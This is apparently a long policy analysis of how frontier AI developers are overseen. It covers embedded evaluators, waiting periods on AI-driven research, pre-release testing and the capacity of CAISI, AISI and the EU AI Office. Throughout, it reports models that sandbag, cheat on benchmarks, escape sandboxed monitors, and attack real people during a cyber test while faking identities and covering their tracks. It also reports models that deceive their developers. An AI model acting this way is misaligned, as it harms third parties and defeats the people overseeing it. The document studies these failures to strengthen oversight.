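Inspectors can choose their own questions, ask for raw logs and speak to engineers without a manager editing the answers. Inspections suit things that change slowly, such as network design or the share of runs that are monitored, but are poorly suited to fast incidents. Agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face by 11 July, so a quarterly inspector would have been very unlikely to be there at the time.

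An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and sees problems as staff do. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting such evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, with company equipment and workspace.

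METR spent most of an 11-week study examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and interviewed about 15 staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

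OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards completed tasks, and can sample checkpoints and monitoring records. Mowshowitz (2026), who describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

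That last restriction is serious because an evaluator would especially want to quote the staff who saw the warning signs in May.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Nuclear power is another precedent. In both industries, the people on site work for a government agency, and the law guarantees their access.

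The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, normally stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. They watch operators in the control room, attend planning meetings and read the records of faults and repairs. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors report hazards to NRC managers, who can demand repairs, propose fines or order a shutdown. NRC policy has long limited inspectors to seven years at one site, so that they don't come to see the plant's managers as colleagues.

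The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assign teams of examiners to the largest US banks year-round. Federal law lets national bank examiners examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can show its examiners privileged legal advice without losing the privilege against anyone else, which removes one common excuse for withholding documents. Examiners send the bank a list of problems to correct, and the agency can follow with a binding order. The OCC rotates the head examiner at a large bank at least every five years, and a senior examiner who leaves government generally can't take a paid job at that bank for a year.

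Continuous oversight can miss serious problems or fail to get them fixed. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid almost to the inner lining, although resident inspectors had been on site throughout. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had found many problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time, and the Federal Reserve counted 31 findings still open when the bank collapsed in 2023. Embedded evaluators at an AI company could fail in both ways, and today's evaluators have no power to force a correction.

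Nuclear inspectors also have detailed operating limits to compare a plant against, while AI evaluators have very few comparable standards. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for talk of "auditing", because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its developers. An embedded evaluator can confirm that a monitor is running or that staff followed a procedure, but must still rely largely on judgement to assess whether a model is safe enough to train further.

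### Limits on automated AI research

In its Anthropic study, METR also estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. If models do more of the work of designing their successors, staff will have less time to examine each generation before it shapes the next.

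Like California's proposed cap on using AI to design its successors, two federal proposals would slow this loop. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, alongside its power to block a release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period as part of an outline for federal law that also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and government power over the pace of development.

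Under Amodei's proposal, a developer that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei would still allow AI to help with some research, since companies have long used models for routine jobs such as filtering data. The aim is to prevent models from building their own successors, one after another, without human understanding. Companies would also have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and existing liability for harm to remain.

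Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026) calls it inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during them.

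Research would continue during a waiting period, because staff would keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days in their model, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the delay recurs with each new model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, found that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

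Lifland's estimate also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version applies only to "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could try to avoid it by training a series of slightly better models. A regulator would need to compare each model with the last one that completed its wait. It would also have to decide what counts as capability research, since a repair to a training program can make a model both safer and more capable.

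The SAFE AI Act's bounds on growth face a harder measurement problem. METR's analysts had unusual access, yet their estimates ranged from barely any acceleration to almost a tripling. A company facing a legal limit would surely argue for the lower figure. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure, and a cap on it might suit California's proposal too. But automated researchers may learn to get more from each experiment, so the regulator would have to lower the cap over time.

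A waiting period looks like the best of these as a first step, despite the modest delay. An evaluator could check compliance from usage logs, and the 60 to 90 days would give outside testers time with the model before it did much of the company's research. It would not have helped prevent the Hugging Face attack, because those agents were taking a test, not designing a successor. Any such law would also take time to pass and apply. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, while Amodei thinks models may soon be able to build their successors unaided.

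### Secrets, delay and evaluators who grow too close

Embedded evaluators see the training methods that competitors and foreign governments would most like to steal. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents this year. In March attackers stole a key that let them run up charges on public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but described both incidents as near-misses. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's equipment, as the team at Anthropic does, so that anyone who broke into METR's systems would find much less. Federal employees can be prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets, and Congress could extend a similar rule to private evaluators.

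Redaction also protects secrets, but it removes the evidence other researchers need to check a conclusion. Cotra's case for publishing that evidence is persuasive while the methods are so unsettled. As with safety frameworks, the regulator should get the unredacted version. The public could get most of the redacted material after a delay, because a training technique that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in a year.

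Companies also worry that outside checks will slow them down. A well-run system should not add much delay, since evaluators can study checkpoints and logs while work continues. Serious incidents cause far longer delays. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, moved staff to security work, and in late August still had its largest planned run on hold. A waiting period, by contrast, is meant to slow the work. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how dangerous one thinks automated research is and how close foreign competitors are.

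The objection about independence is harder to answer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. Experience in banking suggests that the worry is realistic even when examiners work for the government. In 2009, a review that the New York Fed commissioned from the finance professor David Beim found its supervisors too deferential to the banks.

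Anthropic replies that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Rotating them would also help, and barring them from taking a job with the company soon afterwards would remove one motive for leniency. But few people have the skills, and METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so companies that rotated evaluators often would soon run out of experienced replacements. Evaluators would also still depend on the company to invite them. A law that prevented companies from choosing or dismissing their evaluators would address that problem more directly.

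## Testing a model before release

Shortly before release, an outside evaluator can test the finished model with the same safeguards customers will encounter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models this way. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share a model, so it depends on their goodwill.

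### Setting the limit and getting the right model

Before anyone sees a score, the evaluator and the regulator should agree in writing on the danger and the result they would consider unacceptable. Otherwise a company with a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad score, and a hostile evaluator could make the limit stricter. "The model is dangerous at biology" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that people with basic training complete a hazardous laboratory task markedly more often with the model than with a search engine.

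The limit should be some way below the point of real danger, because tests miss things. The EU's code of practice requires such safety margins, according to Apollo Research (2026).

The evaluator needs to test the version that the company will release, because a few more weeks of training can add abilities or weaken refusals. A regulator could later use a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm that the released model is the one that was tested.

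The evaluator also needs that version with and without its safeguards. Tests with safeguards show what an ordinary customer could do, while tests without them show what someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights. An evaluator who sees only the protected version can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or refuses to use it. The unprotected results matter most for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals.

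Companies usually give outside evaluators limited access, information and time, partly because every extra person with deep access is another route for theft. RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, proposes that companies and evaluators agree on common tiers of access and match them to the security risks. That seems sensible, provided that evaluators get the deepest access when they test for the most dangerous abilities.

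### Drawing out what the model can do

The next step, called elicitation, is to get the best performance from the model that a determined user could. Evaluators give it suitable tools, plenty of computing time and repeated attempts, and they may retrain it on similar tasks. An evaluator who skips this step will underestimate what criminals can do with the model a month later.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The EU's code requires elicitation methods that minimise this risk. A model that does much worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones of similar difficulty may be sandbagging, although gaps in its training could produce the same pattern.

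Scores can also be too high, because a model that exploits a flaw in a test may appear to have solved a hard problem that it can't solve. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the benchmark's answers online and tried to decrypt the evaluation data, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A score is therefore unreliable until someone has checked how the model earned it.

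The testing method depends on the danger. The AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, listed automated tests, red-teaming (experts trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of agents. The limits in the table below are illustrations, not legal standards.

| Danger | A suitable test | A result that might be unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | An agent tries to break into a simulated company network | It completes the whole attack on a well-defended network without help |
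| Biological weapons | Novices attempt a safe stand-in for a hazardous task, some with the model and some with only a search engine | The group with the model succeeds far more often |
| Automated AI research | The model and skilled engineers attempt the same research tasks | It matches the engineers on projects that take them weeks |
| Loss of control | An agent does realistic work in a simulated AI company, with chances to sabotage it or exceed its permissions | It sabotages the work or hides what it did |

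Biological tests need a comparison group, because grading a model's answers doesn't show how much the model adds to what a library offers. A model that answers questions about a pathogen correctly may add nothing, while one that corrects a beginner's mistakes could add a great deal.

Loss-of-control tests are the hardest to design because they have to measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. AISI simulates how a model might behave when staff at an AI company use it for safety research. It has tested pre-release versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage that research. Testing only for ability would miss this danger, since a model can be very good at research and still sabotage it.

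### Safeguards, the report and retests

Next, the evaluator attacks the safeguards. AISI found ways to bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

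"Several hours" is a more useful finding than "pass" or "fail" because a regulator can use it to estimate roughly how much skill and patience an attacker needs. It offers limited reassurance, though, since one person can spend those hours and then share the method with thousands. A company that never had its safeguards tested would learn about the weakness from its users. A reported bypass of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 figured in the federal order of June 2026.

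The written report should state the model version, the settings, the number of runs, anything the evaluator couldn't test, and what each percentage is a percentage of. For example, in an AISI experiment that was part of the work behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. That figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs across the test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. If the model refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. A regulator who saw only one of these two escape rates could easily misread it.

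Regulators also need to compare reports from different evaluators. An international network of government testing bodies, which includes Britain and the United States, completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

An evaluation report describes one version of a model in one configuration. If the company trains the model further, gives it new tools or loosens a filter, the old results may no longer hold. Repeating the full evaluation after each small update would be wasteful, so an evaluator could rerun a short, fixed set of tests and repeat the full evaluation only if the scores change or the model gains an important new ability, such as spending money.

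### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose an evaluator tests a safeguard in 300 independent trials and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)^300. The evaluator wants the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

- (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or just under 1%

The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But if people use the model 10 million times a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures daily. The test can't show whether the true number is zero or close to 100,000.

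A model that failed once in 1,000 uses would fail 10,000 times a day, yet it would have a 74% chance of passing all 300 trials. The evaluator would need about 3 million clean trials to bring the limit down to one in a million, and that limit would still allow up to 10 failures a day. Even 10 a day would be serious if each failure gave a user working instructions for a weapon rather than something trivial, such as a rude answer.

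The 1% limit also requires the trials to be independent. An evaluator might reach 300 trials by running 30 scenarios ten times each. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 9.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Customers have longer conversations than testers do, in more languages and with stranger requests. Attackers are a worse problem because they search for a request that works and then repeat it, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against them. The model must also behave in tests as it would in real use, which has become much harder to take for granted.

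### Models that suspect a test

In one of AISI's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation, 凤凰网科技 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model that suspects a test may still behave exactly as it would otherwise, but the evaluator doesn't know whether it does. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of the 300 clean trials above, and only the other 12 trials revealed anything about real use, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 22%. This assumption is pessimistic, but a clean result alone cannot rule it out.

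Anthropic's investigators use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model treats a situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. They found strong signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates the size or even the direction of the change in behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a regulator needs to know how much worse the model might behave when it isn't suspicious, and the 43% figure doesn't measure that.

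Evaluators can't solve the problem by throwing out the runs in which a model mentions a test. Anthropic acknowledged in its assessment of Mythos 5 that the model had significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words. Models can also do more thinking than before without writing it down. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Noticing that a scenario looks artificial is presumably much easier than solving such problems.

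A model's awareness of being tested can make an assessment nearly worthless. When Apollo Research examined early versions of Opus 4.6, it saw so much of this awareness that it thought it could learn little about whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend (its alignment) without substantial further experiments.

If a model can tell when it is being tested, improvements are also hard to interpret. When a new model exceeds its permissions in far fewer test scenarios than its predecessor did, the developer may have trained much of the bad behaviour away, or the new model may be better at recognising tests. If another model with less awareness of testing scored equally well, that would be slight evidence that the improvement was real. Even then, a failure rate of 1% or 2% would be high for a model that does millions of tasks, unless real tasks presented far fewer opportunities to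 exceed its permissions than the test did.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by building scenarios from records of real work and comparing runs in which the model seems to suspect it is being tested with runs in which it doesn't. A limited first release would help more, because the company could compare behaviour in real use with the test results before releasing the model to everyone. But the company would get this evidence only after some outsiders had the model.

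### The July 2026 test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI found that a model on the real internet often reasoned that the people it met there were simulated.

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that agents try to break into. It carried out 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model acted against real people or organisations in nine of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

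In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

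One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. This means the runs weren't independent, so nine in 43 isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Monitoring the evaluation itself might have caught the agent much sooner, but AISI was not doing so.

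The test was partly at fault. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But agents also went outside the task's limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

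Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, so evaluators should weigh good and bad results differently. A model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well, which makes a clean result weaker evidence. The same suspicion is a poor reason to discount an attack, because a model that attacks when it wrongly believes its surroundings are fake will do real damage.

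Weeks before the incident, Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5 as better aligned than all but two earlier Claude models, but warned that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. AISI's more permissive test showed how extreme those actions could be.

### What an evaluator's containment needs

Cutting every test off from the internet would make the tests less informative, although it would be the simplest solution. Dan Lahav, who runs the testing company Irregular, argues in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions as close as possible to the real threat. An obviously fake internet would also make it easier for the model to detect that it is being tested.

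Isolation can also fail. According to OpenAI, Irregular meant to keep some of its tests offline, but a configuration error let OpenAI's models reach the public internet. Anthropic found a similar readiness to do harm when it investigated several incidents in cyber tests. In one, Mythos 5 worked hard to get harmful code onto PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The attack on Hugging Face also began in a cyber test.

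AISI (2026) concluded in October that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It has also added live monitoring of evaluations and reviewed how it designs them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) similarly warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises evaluators to use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

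For most cyber tests, a good compromise would be to let agents read copies of real websites and download approved tools, but require a person to approve anything the agents send out. This would have stopped the GitHub submission while keeping much of the realism. Evaluators should also keep each run separate, so agents can't leave messages for one another, and check beforehand that the task has a legitimate solution.

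Poor containment also interrupts oversight. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and could not resume most testing until around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Under a voluntary scheme, companies can release models during such a gap. A law requiring testing would have to name a second evaluator or specify whether releases must wait.

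### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

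This is good evidence that testing can find serious problems before release, even at a time when models often recognise tests. It also shows that a company will sometimes accept a real setback. The news broke the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

One company's decision to withhold one model doesn't prove that companies will stop themselves, although opponents of compulsory testing could cite it as proof. OpenAI chose the tests, the limit and the consequence. Outsiders heard about the model it withheld, but they would not necessarily hear about a model that another company released after similar results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the decision but calls it negligent to leave such choices to private companies, since a competitor may see a rival's delay as an opportunity.

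The case also doesn't prove that compulsory testing would work. OpenAI's staff had the model, its training records and as much time as the company allowed. An outside evaluator with a few days and restricted access to the model might have missed the deception.

GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, provides a better argument for giving outside tests legal force. On the day OpenAI shelved its successor, AISI published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had stated were real. AISI could publish these results but had no power to hold the model back.

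OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. Their testers should include scenarios that OpenAI's engineers have never seen, because a model trained on the tests its predecessor failed may have learned only to pass those tests.

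## Who could carry out the oversight

Someone outside OpenAI would have to write and run those unfamiliar scenarios. An overseer needs early access to the model, skilled staff, money for computing, independence from the developer and, ideally, the legal power to enforce its demands. No candidate has all of these. The UK's AISI has skilled staff and money but no legal power. The European Union's AI Office has legal power but few specialists. CAISI has skilled staff but little money and no legal power, and the White House has repeatedly intervened in its work.

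### CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In July, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reported that the center had roughly 30 staff, had received about $30 million in total since 2024, and had completed more than 40 evaluations.

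Later figures are no better. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year and mentions departures, so the headcount may have fallen. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for this year because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The think tank IFP considers even $15 million too little for the tasks that the administration's AI plan gives CAISI. According to Rasser, IFP estimates that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. A House bill would raise the budget to only $20 million, the most that House appropriators currently allow.

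Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. CAISI also has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have found some that nobody published.

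CAISI's official duties are a poor fit for this year's incidents. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and does not mention loss of control over American models. It also directs CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help ensure US dominance of international standards. An agency that promotes an industry has a reason to be lenient with it. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

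Political pressure has been a more immediate problem. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. That month, US Senator Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about reports of the ban (Budd, 2026).

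The models CAISI has stopped publishing about seem to be mainly American, and those are the ones a US overseer most needs to report on. The claim that it has stopped publishing altogether is a little too broad, because NIST has since posted material on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models released in June and August.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration also recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. This might bring the centre more attention and money, as some people think, but an evaluator whose findings pass through the White House first will struggle to convince people that those findings are complete.

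### The UK institute and the EU AI Office

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound) and priority access to large public computing facilities. Its budget is nearly six times CAISI's with the loan included and nearly nine times without it. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute in October. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI evaluated more than 30 models in the two years to December 2025. It has tested many more since.

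A minister told the House of Lords in June that very few organisations had been able to examine both Mythos and Fable before their release, and that AISI was among them (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because that access is voluntary, AISI has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. The British government also has an interest in good relations, because its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

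AISI's accountability to Parliament is also weaker than it should be. In September the Business and Trade Committee complained that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of its request to meet the institute, and was then offered a date when members were away.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from developers, obtain access to their models and require them to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million fines in the American state laws.

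But the office has few staff to use these powers. Before they took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forkast put the total staff at roughly 165 in August. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone and considers the office's projected budget inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which would ease the shortage. After four months of enforcement, the office has no testing record to compare with AISI's.

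American officials can't rely on the EU alone. Its powers depend on a company putting its model on the European market, so if a developer released a model in the United States first, Americans could be using it for months before the EU scrutinized it.

### State agencies and California's verifiers

State agencies have some legal power over developers, but they mostly read reports. California has started to acquire expertise. Michael Chen, who wrote *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi and others, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. A few such hires could make the office much better at assessing reports, but would not equip it to test models itself.

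In September Newsom signed two bills intended to bring in expertise from outside government. SB 813 sets up certification for independent verification organisations. They will apply to the Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's administration and will set the criteria. To qualify, an organisation needs enough technical expertise to review models objectively for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The order from the State of California gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedure, so certified organisations are unlikely to start work before the second half of that year.

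AB 1405 requires AI auditors to meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity. Under a 2025 version of the bill, auditors would enrol through a state website, where anyone could also report an auditor's misconduct. This registration makes auditors traceable and provides a channel for complaints, but unlike certification, it doesn't establish that they are competent. The responsible agency has until 1 December 2027 to set up the scheme, just before Illinois's compulsory annual audits begin in 2028.

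A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further than these optional schemes. According to Transformer, it would require large developers to retain a verification organisation licensed by CAISI, though they would not have to follow its recommendations.

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on a scheme to verify companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments against standards that a verification organisation considered adequate. This scheme has a serious flaw, because a developer that could choose its verifier could look for a lenient standard as well as a lenient examiner. The state should set the standard itself, even if it has to borrow most of the text from experts.

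### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, are not among the six. In December the White House and the companies agreed dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

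- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after the attack on Hugging Face. But a company only has to hire its auditor by December, and Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The company will also write the minimum standards that the auditor checks, and the auditor may start work a month before those standards exist.

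The government has little means of enforcing any of this. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force that agreed the dates has no statutory authority. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the administration has considered giving the Accord legal force. Until it does, a company could hire a weak auditor, or ignore a good one, without breaking the law.

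| Candidate | Access to unreleased models | Skill and money | Who pays | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | By voluntary agreement | About 30 staff; $10–15 million a year | US government | None |
| AISI | By voluntary agreement | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | UK government | None |
| EU AI Office | By legal demand | About 40 safety staff before August | EU | Access, corrective measures, fines |
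| California agencies | Mostly reports only | Few testing resources | State | Fines through the attorney general |
| Certified verification organisations | Whatever the developer agrees to | Depends on who applies in 2027 | Probably the developer | None |
| Auditors under the Accord | Whatever the contract allows | Varies by firm | The developer | None |

### How many models twenty evaluators could review

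Suppose an overseer has four teams of five evaluators. Each team needs six weeks to review a model and works 48 weeks a year.

- 4 teams × 48 weeks = 192 team-weeks a year
- 192 ÷ 6 = 32 reviews a year

No regulator keeps a public list of frontier releases, but we can name twelve from 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 (counted here together with Fable 5), Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon. The other three, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, are Chinese open-weight models, which a US overseer would probably have to test after release. This count leaves out xAI and Meta, so the true number could easily be twice as high. We use 25 as the upper estimate.

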